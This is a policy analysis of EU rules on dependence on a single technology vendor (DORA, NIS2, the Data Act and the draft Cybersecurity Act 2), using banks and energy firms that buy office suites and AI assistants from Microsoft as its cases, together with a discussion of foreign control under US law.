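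A vendor can create concentration risk without being dominant. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security software company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks and airlines. CrowdStrike's market share was well below the 50% at which EU courts presume dominance. The damage was so great because many essential organisations used the software, and the software ran so deep inside Windows that the computers could not start without a repair. In November 2026 DNB warned that only a few cybersecurity companies protect financial institutions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *DNB warns AI, cyberattacks and debt could rock financial system*).

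Dominance depends largely on whether customers would leave if the price rose, while concentration risk depends largely on how fast they could leave if the service stopped. A bank that could move to a rival within two years may have bargaining power over its vendor, but it would still have no email if the service stopped tomorrow.

### What a bank must do before and after it signs

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. It covers their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT), including online office suites and AI assistants. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under the regulation.

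The strictest duties apply when a service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, soundness, continuity of service or compliance with its licence conditions. The bank decides which of its functions qualify, and its supervisor can challenge the decision.

Before signing any ICT contract, a bank must check the supplier, look for conflicts of interest and consider whether the contract would add to its concentration risk. Under Article 29, the two warning signs for critical or important functions are a provider that the bank could not easily replace and several contracts with the same provider or closely connected ones. A bank that already gets identity, email and files from Microsoft and wants to add Copilot for a critical function would probably show both. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives,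 such as using a different provider.

Article 29 requires an assessment but does not prescribe its result, so a bank may conclude that Microsoft's integration and security outweigh the extra dependence and sign the contract.

DORA does not cap a bank's reliance on one vendor. According to its preamble, rigid caps could hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. Using several vendors is also optional, though supervisors can press for it. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) describes such pressure on clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial trades.

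A bank's contract with its provider must state where the provider processes data, which service levels it guarantees and how the bank gets its data back. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the bank inspect and audit the provider, and require the provider to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves to a replacement. A small bank can hardly negotiate these terms individually with Microsoft, so in practice it depends on Microsoft's standard contract supplement for financial firms.

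Article 28, in the text published by the Council of the EU, also requires the bank to keep a register of all its ICT contracts and show it to its supervisor on request. The bank must be able to end a contract if, for example, the provider seriously breaks the law or has shown weaknesses in protecting data. For critical or important functions, it needs a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan that lets it leave the provider without disrupting its business or its service to clients, and it must identify alternative solutions in advance.

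### Microsoft as a critical third-party provider

On 18 November 2025, the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities announced which suppliers matter most to the financial sector, based on the banks' registers (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). The criteria include a provider's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) counts 19 providers. According to PwC Legal, they include Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Amazon's and Google's cloud companies, the data-centre operator Equinix and the financial data supplier Bloomberg.

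A gatekeeper's duties apply only to the services, such as Azure, that the Commission lists when it designates the company, but the supervisory authorities can examine any of Microsoft's ICT services that financial firms rely on. They did not have to find that Microsoft dominates a market or has treated anyone unfairly.

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or to the use of subcontractors. If a provider refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

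The overseer cannot impose that penalty on a provider for ignoring a recommendation. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it will not, and the overseer can then make a refusal public. National supervisors can act only against the customers, but as a last resort they can order banks to suspend the service or end the contract. A supervisor would hesitate to give such an order for Microsoft 365, because a bank without a working alternative would suffer more than Microsoft.

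Overseers also cannot order Microsoft to sell Copilot separately, lower a price or give a rival assistant access to mailboxes. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers, even where the list includes an EU subsidiary. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the local authorities do not object. AFM and DNB want an oversight system that is easier to enforce.

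### Energy companies

Energy companies have no equivalent of DORA. Their main duties come from NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in essential sectors, which covers electricity, gas, oil, hydrogen and district heating. The Dutch law that implements it was due to take effect on 15 August 2026, according to DNB's *Dutch supervisory authorities urge faster action on digital autonomy* (2026), almost two years after the EU's deadline.

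Article 21 of NIS2 requires companies to manage the security of their supply chain, including their relationships with direct suppliers. They must consider each supplier's vulnerabilities and security practices. They also need backups and disaster recovery plans. Managers must approve and supervise these measures and can be personally liable. National law must allow fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most important companies.

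The NIS2 duties focus on whether a supplier is secure, and only indirectly on whether the company could do without it. The directive does not require a register of contracts, a concentration assessment or an exit plan for each critical service. An energy company that buys everything from one well-protected vendor may find compliance easier than one that has to check six smaller suppliers.

The EU's electricity cybersecurity code comes closer to addressing dependence. This Commission regulation, in force since June 2024, applies to companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border electricity flows. Its minimum supply-chain controls must include criteria for diversifying sources of supply and limiting vendor lock-in. Grid operators draft the controls and regulators approve them, so the strength of the duty depends on the approved text. The code sets no maximum share for one supplier. It concerns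 the systems that matter to cross-border flows, so the controls would not normally cover an office suite used only for correspondence.

The energy case study by Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues divides the sector's software into industrial control, grid management, customer systems and trading platforms. It finds that control, grid and trading software increasingly relies on non-EU vendors and cloud platforms. Office suites are not one of the four groups, but the study also examines the security tools that protect all four, including identity and access management, a field that American and Israeli vendors dominate.

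An energy company that uses its office suite's identity service for engineers' remote access creates a route from its email to its grid. In December 2015, attackers entered the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors through infected email attachments, stole login details and used them to cut power to about 225,000 customers. Separate identity systems for email and remote access would make such an attack harder, even if the company kept the same office suite.

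### Switching rights under the Data Act

The Data Act, an EU regulation whose switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of online services the right to change provider or move the service to their own computers. It covers software as a service, including the online parts of an office suite. The contract must let the customer leave with no more than two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. The provider can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer can extend the period once for as long as it considers appropriate. After the move, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data.

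Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for the switch itself, including data transfer, but only what it costs them. From that date, they may not charge for it at all. A customer that stays with its provider and uses a second one in parallel may still have to pay transfer costs.

This change will save office suite customers little. A bank that moves 100 terabytes of files and would have paid €0.08 per gigabyte saves €8,000. If the same bank has a three-year contract for 1,000 users at €30 per user per month and leaves after the first year, the remaining fees come to €720,000. The Data Act does not count a penalty for early termination as a switching charge. A court might still find an excessive penalty unlawful as an obstacle to switching, but the bank would have to take the risk that it does not.

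The Act also gives office suite customers less help when switching providers than it gives customers who rent servers. A provider of basic computing infrastructure must help the customer reach comparable results on the new service. A provider of finished software must offer open interfaces free of charge and export the customer's data in a common machine-readable format, but it does not have to make a competitor's spreadsheet run the bank's macros. The export right covers data that the customer puts in or generates, but not the provider's trade secrets, so Microsoft could argue that it need not hand over the index Copilot uses to search a customer's files.

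In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for custom-made services and for smaller providers under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The proposal would also let smaller providers include proportionate early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. As proposed, the exemptions would not cover Microsoft's standard suite, and the ban on switching charges would remain.

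The law professor Dennis-Kenji Kipker attributes banks' lock-in to interfaces, transfer fees and missing interoperability in *Azure-Zwang per Lizenz*, an October 2026 opinion piece for IT Finanzmagazin. Of these, the January change removes only the fees.

### A bank that buys everything from one vendor

A hypothetical bank with 5,000 employees takes identity, email, files and an AI assistant from one vendor. Under DORA, the bank has to start from its functions and identify which of these services each one needs, because the regulation does not classify software products as critical.

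| Service | What depends on it | Supports a critical function? | What the exit plan needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Logins to the payment system and to the other three services | Yes | Emergency accounts and a second directory outside the vendor's system |
| Email | Payment queries from other banks, contact with clients in a crisis | Probably | A standby mail service that can take over the bank's own domain |
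| Files | Loan contracts, instructions for restoring systems | Partly | Regular copies, with permissions, in open formats and another company's storage |
| AI assistant | Drafts and summaries; later, the first review of suspicious payments | At first no, later probably yes | Staff who can still do the work, and a list of the tasks the assistant has taken over |

The identity service deserves the most attention, because if it fails, employees cannot reach the other services even if those are still running. They may also be unable to open the recovery instructions stored among their files. AFM and DNB observe that banks often treat email as one of their less sensitive functions. That is reasonable for newsletters, but less so if the same account opens both the mailbox and the payment system.

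The assistant's classification may change without a new purchase. Institutions told AFM and DNB in 2025 that losing their generative AI tools would reduce their efficiency only slightly. But once a bank uses the assistant to sort suspicious payments and has reassigned the staff who did this before, losing it could put the bank in breach of money-laundering rules. The bank must tell its supervisor when a function becomes critical or important, so it has to notice the change. A yearly review of contracts could miss it, because the contract would be the same.

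An office software vendor's assistant may run on another company's language model. Microsoft uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and when it first added Anthropic's to Copilot in September 2025, they ran outside Microsoft's environment. A bank may therefore depend on a chain of the suite vendor, the model maker and another cloud company. Article 29 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the bank to assess whether such a chain would limit its ability to monitor the service, or its supervisor's ability to supervise the bank.

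For a critical function, the bank should know which model handles which task, where that model runs, and how much notice the vendor will give before replacing it. A new model may give different results for the same payments, so the bank would have to test it first. An assistant that uses models from two makers gives the bank some protection if one maker fails, but none if the suite vendor fails. A second assistant may help less than it seems if both use OpenAI's models.

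A credible exit plan treats planned and sudden departures separately. If the bank leaves because of price or quality, it can use the Data Act's notice and transition periods, move one department at a time and retrain employees. AFM and DNB describe switching platforms as a costly project that takes several years, so the bank would almost certainly need to extend the Act's standard 30-day transition period.

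A sudden exit leaves the bank no time to export its files. Copying 100 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than nine days even at full speed, and the bank cannot copy anything once it loses access. It must therefore have copies and emergency accounts in place beforehand, and control its internet domain through a different company so that it can redirect its mail.

AFM and DNB cite Amsterdam Trade Bank as an example of a single firm losing access to services. The Russian-owned Dutch bank went bankrupt in April 2022 after international sanctions. Institutions admitted to the two regulators that their contingency plans largely do not cover losing several major providers at once.

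The bank also has to test the plan. It could block the vendor's identity service for 300 employees on a Saturday and measure how long they need to send a payment, reach a client and find a loan contract. Even if they could not finish by evening, the bank would learn more from the test than from a plan that assumes a smooth migration to an unnamed alternative.

### The Dutch supervisors' advice and the banks' objections

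On 10 July 2026 the Dutch financial supervisors AFM and DNB took a common position with the country's competition (ACM), data protection (AP) and digital infrastructure (RDI) authorities. *De route naar digitale autonomie* says that dependence on a few mostly non-European suppliers is still growing despite wide political support for reducing it. It advises organisations to buy together, set common technical requirements for suppliers and invest jointly in European services. The advice is addressed to governments and other companies as well as banks, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch watchdogs urge Europe’s banks to pool buying power*, presents it mainly as advice to banks.

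Companies often hesitate to buy jointly because they fear breaking competition law. The supervisors say the law allows many forms of joint purchasing, and their view is more credible because the Dutch competition authority signed the paper. A group of banks buying a standard suite could ask for terms that none of them would get alone, such as a full export of permissions or longer notice of model changes.

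Joint purchasing can also increase concentration risk. If all Dutch banks moved to the same small European provider, each could get a better contract, but the sector would still depend on one company, perhaps a less robust one. AFM and DNB warned in 2025 that using European suppliers does not automatically remove lock-in or concentration.

The five supervisors go further for vital processes, such as payments and securities trading. They want a European fallback to be a basic condition and ask lawmakers to make it compulsory. For now this is only advice and creates no new duties. The proposal would also let banks keep an American vendor as their main supplier.

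Banks' main objection is quality. They argue that Europe cannot yet match the quality and scale of Microsoft's and Google's services, according to a Financial Times analysis that Techzine summarised before the July advice. Firms interviewed by AFM and DNB said that European cloud providers typically offer only basic services. These firms have an interest in avoiding an expensive move, but they also have to run the systems. The supervisors largely accept the firms' description of the market, but consider higher costs or fewer functions defensible for a transition period if the bank gains control.

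The cost depends heavily on how much the bank duplicates. If a standby suite costs €12 per user per month, the hypothetical bank would pay €720,000 a year to cover all 5,000 employees, but €43,200 to cover only the 300 who handle payments and crises. Administration and testing would add to both figures. Cost is a strong objection to a complete second suite but a much weaker one to a fallback for vital work, which the supervisors put first.

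Firms also told AFM and DNB that DORA encourages concentration. Every supplier adds checks, contract terms and entries in the register, so "the fewer providers, the less paperwork". Some smaller IT suppliers have left the financial sector because they could not or would not meet the requirements. Microsoft can spread the cost of compliance over thousands of financial customers, but a European vendor with twenty cannot. AFM and DNB agreed with most of the firms' points and promised to examine whether DORA and their own supervision discourage banks from choosing European suppliers.

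## Proposed limits on reliance on a single supplier

DORA lets a bank buy everything from one vendor after weighing the alternatives. Two plans that the European Commission announced in 2026 could each force some companies to use several suppliers. Both respond mainly to Europe's dependence on China. The Cybersecurity Act 2 is a draft regulation on information and communication technology (ICT) in critical sectors, and the European Parliament and the member states are negotiating its text. The diversification law would make companies spread their purchases of important supplies, but the Commission does not appear to have published a draft.

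### From risk assessment to ban

The draft regulation, the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), covers companies and public bodies in the 18 sectors of the NIS2 Directive, including banking and energy. It deals with "non-technical" risks, such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier, which no security update can remove. The Commission would act mostly through implementing acts, detailed decisions that a qualified majority of member states can block. The general procedure runs as follows:

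1. The Commission or at least three member states ask the NIS Cooperation Group, a body of national cybersecurity authorities, to assess the risks in an ICT supply chain. The group has six months. If the Commission sees a significant threat, it can consult the member states and make the assessment itself.
2. The Commission identifies the key ICT assets in that chain. It considers whether they perform essential and sensitive functions, whether an incident could cause serious disruption or leak data, and whether only a few suppliers make them.
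3. The Commission can designate a country that poses "serious and structural" non-technical risks.
4. It then lists the high-risk suppliers, which are companies based in a designated country or controlled from it.
5. It bans certain types of organisation from using these suppliers' components in key assets, after a transition period, or imposes other measures.

The criteria for designating a country fit China closely. One criterion is whether the country's law makes companies report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021. The United States has no comparable general duty, so Microsoft was never a likely target of this step.

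A high-risk supplier would also lose access to European cybersecurity certificates, to cybersecurity standard-setting, and to public tenders and EU funding for key assets. Control can come through management as well as ownership, and Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) notes that having executive management in a designated country is enough. A supplier can ask for an exemption if it proves that the country cannot interfere with its products, but the law firm CMS, in *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, expects few to meet that standard.

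The draft would also let the Commission, in exceptional circumstances, ban components from one named non-EU company without designating a country. The Commission would need sufficient reason to think the components pose a significant non-technical risk to the economy or society of at least three member states, and the company would have a right to be heard first.

For telecoms networks, the draft itself lists the key assets and contains the ban. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove high-risk components after the Commission publishes the list of suppliers.

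### Diversification without a high-risk supplier

The Commission could order an organisation to diversify even if none of its suppliers is high-risk. Article 103(2) lets it impose seven kinds of measure, including "diversification of supply", disclosing suppliers to the authorities, limiting data transfers outside the EU and restricting outsourcing. The measure has to address a risk found in a completed risk assessment, but the article does not require a supplier to be listed or a country to be designated.

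Freshfields presents these measures as the alternative when a full ban would be disproportionate. The Commission would probably use them that way, but the wording does not limit them to such cases.

It is harder to say which risks justify an order. The framework addresses non-technical risks, so Microsoft or a bank could argue that a dependable vendor with a large market share does not pose one. The Commission could reply that reducing dependence is one of the law's aims. When it presented the proposal, it mentioned "undue foreign interference and critical dependencies" together, according to TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers*. An assessment that combined a foreign vendor, few alternatives and a plausible way for its government to interrupt the service would be much easier to defend in court than one based on market share alone.

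Article 103 sets no minimum number of suppliers and no maximum share. The Commission may add technical and methodological requirements, so an implementing act could later set a percentage. Before adopting such an act, the Commission must assess the economic effects and the available alternatives, and it must review the act at least every 36 months.

The draft mostly uses the term "ICT components". Inspectors could ask for the composition of an organisation's "hardware or software products", which suggests that software counts. Because an office suite also runs as a service in the vendor's data centres, Microsoft could dispute whether a customer "installs" or "integrates" it. That defence is weak because the article on bans also lists "use".

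Few parts of an office suite would be good candidates for key assets. The identity service is the strongest in a bank, because payment staff cannot log in without it. Mail and file storage could qualify because a breach would leak data. A word processor could hardly qualify, so an order might require a second supplier of identity services but place no limits on Word. The Commission could also write the rule for public administration, which would then cover the EU's own institutions, which use Microsoft's software.

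### Fines on customers and the state of negotiations

The customer that breaks a rule would pay the fine. Member states would set fines within maximums based on the worldwide turnover of the customer's whole corporate group. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €100 million (1%) for failing to disclose its suppliers, €200 million (2%) for ignoring an order to diversify, and €700 million (7%) for using banned components.

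In late November 2026 the member states reportedly gave up the power to designate countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, attributes the change to fear of Chinese trade retaliation. Chinese equipment makers such as Huawei could still face restrictions because the EU would assess individual companies instead, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026). Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis objected that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

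This change also affects American vendors. Under the January draft, the general ban could apply to Microsoft only if the Commission designated the United States, which was politically extremely unlikely. If companies are assessed individually, the ban could apply to Microsoft without that designation, although the Commission would still have to show that the company posed a risk. The change does not by itself affect diversification orders, which never depended on a country being designated.

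The two institutions also disagree on the deadline for removing risky suppliers. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September that Parliament had shortened the 36-month removal period to two years, while Spain wanted four. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported that the member states proposed a flexible deadline that depends on the security risk, the state of the network and the alternatives.

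Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains* reports that Spain, Portugal and Estonia each asked for national governments to have a stronger role in the decisions. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on one text, so none of the proposed duties applies yet.

### What is known about the diversification law

Press reports in May 2026 described internal plans to require companies in sectors such as chemicals and machinery to buy key components from at least three suppliers, and to cap any one supplier's share at 30 to 40%. The Commission has not proposed these figures in a legal text.

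On 5 June the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called for a "diversification instrument" that would compel companies in critical sectors to look for different suppliers (Gijs, *EU trade chief calls for tool to diversify supply away from China*, 2026). The proposal focused mainly on computer chips and rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Two weeks later Commission President Ursula von der Leyen confirmed that a law would come, but suggested that it might prove unnecessary if companies reduced their dependence on China themselves (The News International, *EU moves to propose diversification law to cut reliance on China*, 2026). At the end of October the Commission was still preparing the law, and companies were asking which sectors it would cover (Euronews, *EU's push to reduce reliance on China could come at a price*, 2026).

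No draft of the proposed limits covers software, and the public statements concern physical supplies that Europe buys from China. The Commission could add software, but it would need a different justification because Europe buys its office suites mainly from the United States. The 40% cap is still worth testing on an office suite, because a diversification order under the Cybersecurity Act 2 would need its own measure.

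### What a 40% share would measure

A cap on the share of components bought from one supplier is fairly easy to apply when the components are alike. A machine builder that buys 1,000 motors a year can count how many came from each factory. An office suite has no such unit to count, so the supplier's share depends on what is measured.

The table applies a 40% cap to a bank whose largest office software vendor is A. The monthly prices per user are invented. The functions are identity, email, documents, files and meetings, plus the assistant and security software where the bank buys them separately.

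| Arrangement | A's share of spending | Staff who depend on A | A's share of functions | Effect if A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has A's suite (€30), B's assistant (€20) and C's security software (€25) | 40% | 100% | 71% | Nearly all office work stops |
| 40% of staff use A's suite (€30), 40% use B's (€14) and 20% use C's (€10) | 61% | 40% | 40% | 40% of staff lose their tools |
| A supplies identity and email (€12), B documents and files (€12), C meetings (€6) | 40% | 100% | 40% | Nobody can log in |

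If the cap is measured by spending, the bank exceeds it only in the arrangement that would protect it best. The bank could comply by buying enough expensive software from other suppliers, without replacing any part of A's suite. If A cut the price of its suite from €30 to €20, its share in the top row would fall from 40% to 31%, though the bank would depend on it just as much. A bank that installed LibreOffice on every computer as a fallback would get no credit for it, because the software is free.

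Counting functions works better, but it gives the bottom row a good score even though the bank there needs all three vendors at once. Counting the staff who depend on each vendor comes closest to measuring the damage from a failure, but it misses services that the suites share. If the three suites in the middle row all used A's identity service, a failure at A would stop the whole bank even though only 40% of the staff used A's suite.

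### Whether a bank can run three suites

A bank can run three suites, and large organisations often run two. The main difficulty is collaboration between staff on different suites. If the bank in the middle row assigned its staff at random, 64% of all pairs of colleagues would be on different suites, and every spreadsheet or calendar they shared would depend on how well the suites work together. Giving each department a single suite would lower that figure sharply, but a failure would then stop a whole department, such as payments, instead of a few people in each.

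The bank would also need three sets of permissions, three security reviews and three groups of administrators. AFM and DNB found that such duplication is almost always too expensive, and office software is unlikely to be an exception.

There may also be too few vendors. If a 40% cap applied to every organisation, Microsoft and Google, which now share nearly the whole market, could together supply at most 80%. Much smaller vendors would have to provide the remaining 20%. A rule for a few critical sectors would require less from these smaller vendors, but those sectors have the strictest security requirements. A bank that moved 40% of its staff from Microsoft to Google would still depend on American vendors, a concern that the proposed cloud sovereignty rules address separately.

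### An assistant from another company

A bank that keeps Microsoft 365 but replaces Copilot with another company's assistant still depends on Microsoft for its office suite. If the assistant fails, employees can keep working in the suite without it, but if Microsoft's mail service fails, the assistant has no new mail to read. The switch therefore protects the bank against a bad or overpriced assistant and gives a rival vendor a customer, but it does little to help if the bank loses Microsoft's services.

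Some outside assistants are a partial exception because they build their own index of a customer's documents on separate servers. If that index includes copies of the text, employees might still find a loan contract or a recovery instruction during a failure. The bank would have to arrange this deliberately, including a way for employees to log in to the assistant without Microsoft's identity service.

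The wording of the Cybersecurity Act 2 covers diversification of components and of "components included in ICT components", a phrase that could include a language model inside an assistant. Copilot already uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Microsoft could argue that a customer's supply of models is diversified even if the customer buys everything from Microsoft. That would be true of the models, but the customer would still depend on Microsoft for email. An order that named the function to protect, such as logging in or reaching clients, would avoid this dispute.

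### Multi-vendor advice and Huawei bans in 5G

The closest precedent is the 5G toolbox of January 2020. Besides restrictions on high-risk suppliers, it recommended that each operator have a multi-vendor strategy to avoid depending on one supplier. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, call the Cybersecurity Act 2 the natural next step after the toolbox.

The restrictions came slowly and unevenly. By June 2023, 24 member states had passed or were preparing laws that let them restrict suppliers, but only ten had used such powers. Sweden excluded Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE, from its new 5G networks in 2020 and gave operators until January 2025 to remove existing equipment. Germany waited until July 2024, when its operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. They also agreed to replace, by the end of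 2029, the Chinese software that manages the rest of those networks, but they could keep Huawei's antennas.

The multi-vendor advice achieved less. In a July 2020 progress report, member states said they had difficulty designing multi-vendor strategies, partly because some equipment did not work together and some countries were too small to support several suppliers. Both problems apply to office software. An operator that mixes two makers' equipment in one area has to test every combination, much as an IT department has to test whether one suite opens another's files properly.

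Excluding a supplier can conflict with diversifying, because banning one vendor from a concentrated market makes it more concentrated unless another vendor takes its place. In 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The ban left operators relying mainly on Ericsson and Nokia, so the government had to publish a separate strategy for attracting new suppliers. If the EU ever barred Microsoft from banks' office systems, the nearest large replacement would be Google, and the market would likewise become more concentrated.

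The European Commission used the toolbox's record to argue for binding rules. According to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), it considered more voluntary assessments, and a law that would only make the 5G measures binding, before choosing a framework for all critical sectors. It estimates that removing high-risk equipment would cost mobile operators €3.4 to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or €10.2 to €12.9 billion in total. This estimate covers only mobile networks, and the Commission could not sensibly estimate the cost of a ban or a diversification order for office software before knowing which assets the measure would cover.

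### Gas supply and the rule for losing the largest source

Šefčovič modelled his diversification instrument on the Energy Union, according to *EU trade chief wants a new tool to break Europe's dependence* (Stan, 2026). The Energy Union is an EU programme, begun in 2015, to connect national energy markets and reduce dependence on single suppliers. Russia still provided about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021, but its share had fallen to about 19% by 2024.

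Most of that fall came after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its own deliveries. The European wholesale price briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, up from about €20 in early 2021. Earlier investment in pipelines and terminals helped the countries that could already receive gas from elsewhere. In January 2026 the EU adopted a regulation to end the remaining Russian imports in stages by late 2027. The EU has partly replaced its dependence on Russia with dependence on the United States, which now supplies more than half of its liquefied gas imports.

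Gas is easier to diversify than software. Households don't notice when American gas replaces Russian gas, but a bank that changes its office suite has to retrain staff, convert files and rebuild permissions.

The EU's gas rules do contain a more useful idea than a cap. Since 2010 they have required countries to meet the "N-1" standard, which tests whether the system could cope without its largest single piece of infrastructure:

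N-1 = (total daily supply capacity − capacity of the largest source) ÷ highest daily demand

The result must be at least 100%. Suppose a country has three pipelines with capacities of 50, 30 and 20 units a day, and needs 45 units on its coldest day. Without the largest pipeline it can still receive 50 units, which is 111% of what it needs, so it passes.

The N-1 test also works well for office suites. Suppose the hypothetical bank with 5,000 employees, 300 of whom handle payments and crises, keeps a standby suite for those 300. It scores 100% because it could still equip everyone who does vital work if it lost its main vendor. Yet that vendor would supply about 94% of the bank's suite licences, far above a 40% cap. A bank that split its staff among three suites would satisfy the cap, but would fail the N-1 test if all its payment staff used the same suite and had no substitute.

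The gas standard also shows how such a test can miss dependence on one supplier. It counted pipelines and terminals, not the countries that supplied the gas, so Germany met it even though more than half of its gas imports came from Russia in 2021. A software version would have to count two suites as one source if they relied on the same identity service or data centres. Supervisors would have to check this regularly because vendors change subcontractors.

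### The case for compulsion and industry's objections

The best argument for mandatory limits is that a company does not bear the full cost of depending on one supplier. A bank that buys everything from Microsoft saves money every year. If the service fails, the bank covers its own losses, but not those of shops and households that cannot make payments because several banks went down at once. Each bank can therefore make a reasonable choice and still leave the sector more exposed than its members would want. It is also harder for one bank to fund alternatives alone, because a small European vendor cannot improve its product much for one customer.

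A government can also exploit a dependence that companies regard as an ordinary purchase. Bermingham (2026), in *EU needs a ‘dedicated instrument’ to unwind China dependencies, trade chief says*, links the plan for compulsory diversification to the pressure that China's export controls put on European industry. That pressure came from the Chinese government restricting what suppliers could sell, not from a sudden drop in the suppliers' quality or rise in their prices.

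Telecoms companies have raised the most concrete objections. The heads of 17 European operators warned that removing high-risk equipment could use up money meant for 5G and 6G and disrupt service, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in publicising the warning, and the operators would have to pay for the removal, but the Commission also estimates a high cost. That cost is a better argument for a longer deadline than for having no rule, since operators replace much of this equipment anyway as it ages. Office software has no similar replacement cycle, so a subscription could continue indefinitely unless a rule or a better offer ended it.

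German industry's position paper, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, calls the proposal a missed opportunity to simplify the rules and points to the high number of implementing acts. The objection to implementing acts is stronger for diversification than for bans. A company can comply with a list of banned suppliers, but it would not know what the duty to diversify required until the Commission wrote the implementing act. A bank deciding in 2027 whether to sign a five-year contract for an office suite and its AI assistant could not know whether it would later have to move some of its staff to another supplier's software. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by letting existing contracts run out before a duty applied.

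China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, calls the idea of non-technical risk "highly subjective and arbitrary". China is defending its own suppliers, but judging how a government might use a supplier does require political judgment, because inspecting code cannot settle the question. The draft partly addresses this by listing criteria for countries and giving suppliers the right to be heard. If the member states drop the designation of countries, they would also drop the most detailed criteria, and companies would need equally clear ones for decisions about individual suppliers.

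## Foreign control as a security risk: the proposed cloud sovereignty rules

Foreign control becomes a security risk when a vendor's home government has the legal power to make the vendor hand over a customer's data or stop the service. Using several vendors does not remove this risk unless they answer to different governments. A ministry that buys email from Microsoft, file storage from Google and meetings from Zoom has three suppliers, but the US government can give orders to all of them. Buying everything from one French vendor would leave the ministry with little exposure to American orders, though it would depend heavily on a single supplier.

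Storing data in Europe does not remove the risk of foreign control. Microsoft can keep a customer's files in Frankfurt, but its parent company in Washington State remains subject to American law.

### What American law allows

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. It grew out of a dispute over emails in Microsoft's Dublin data centre. American prosecutors demanded them in 2013, Microsoft refused and won on appeal, and Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court.

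Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read emails, so the Act does not let them search European files at will. The provider can challenge a warrant that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act creates a specific procedure for this only where the other country has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the EU began negotiating its own in 2019. The EU claims similar powers. Since August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let a prosecutor in one member state order providers that serve the EU to produce data stored anywhere.

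The power to stop a service comes from US sanctions law. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the US president can declare a national emergency and forbid American companies to deal with named foreigners, without a judge's prior approval.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss email provider.

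Microsoft answered that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of Khan, the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true, because the court could keep its service while Khan lost an account. Microsoft did not say whether it or the court took the final step, or under what pressure.

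The case is good evidence that American sanctions can lead to an official in Europe losing a work account. It does not show that the US government would cut off a whole ministry, and it did not involve handing over data. The newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court had nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from a company owned by the German state.

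Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, came under sanctions in August 2025. He told Le Monde that American companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. Using several American suppliers did not protect him.

### Microsoft's assurances

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that American authorities would never receive French citizens' data without French approval. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Under the CLOUD Act, no American provider could give that guarantee. His statement that it had never happened is reassuring but hard to check, since American courts can forbid a provider to tell its customer about a request.

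That April, Microsoft had already promised European customers to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, where European partners could use them if Microsoft had to suspend those operations. In June it added controls that put European staff in charge of engineers' remote access, and it offered to let customers hold their own encryption keys.

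The Dublin case makes the promise to sue somewhat credible, but a company normally has to obey a sanctions order while challenging it. The copy of the code would help only if a partner had enough servers and trained staff to take over quickly. In its draft law, the European Commission concludes that such tailored offers do not solve the main problems, which are the reach of foreign law and the possible disruption of the service.

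### Four levels of assurance

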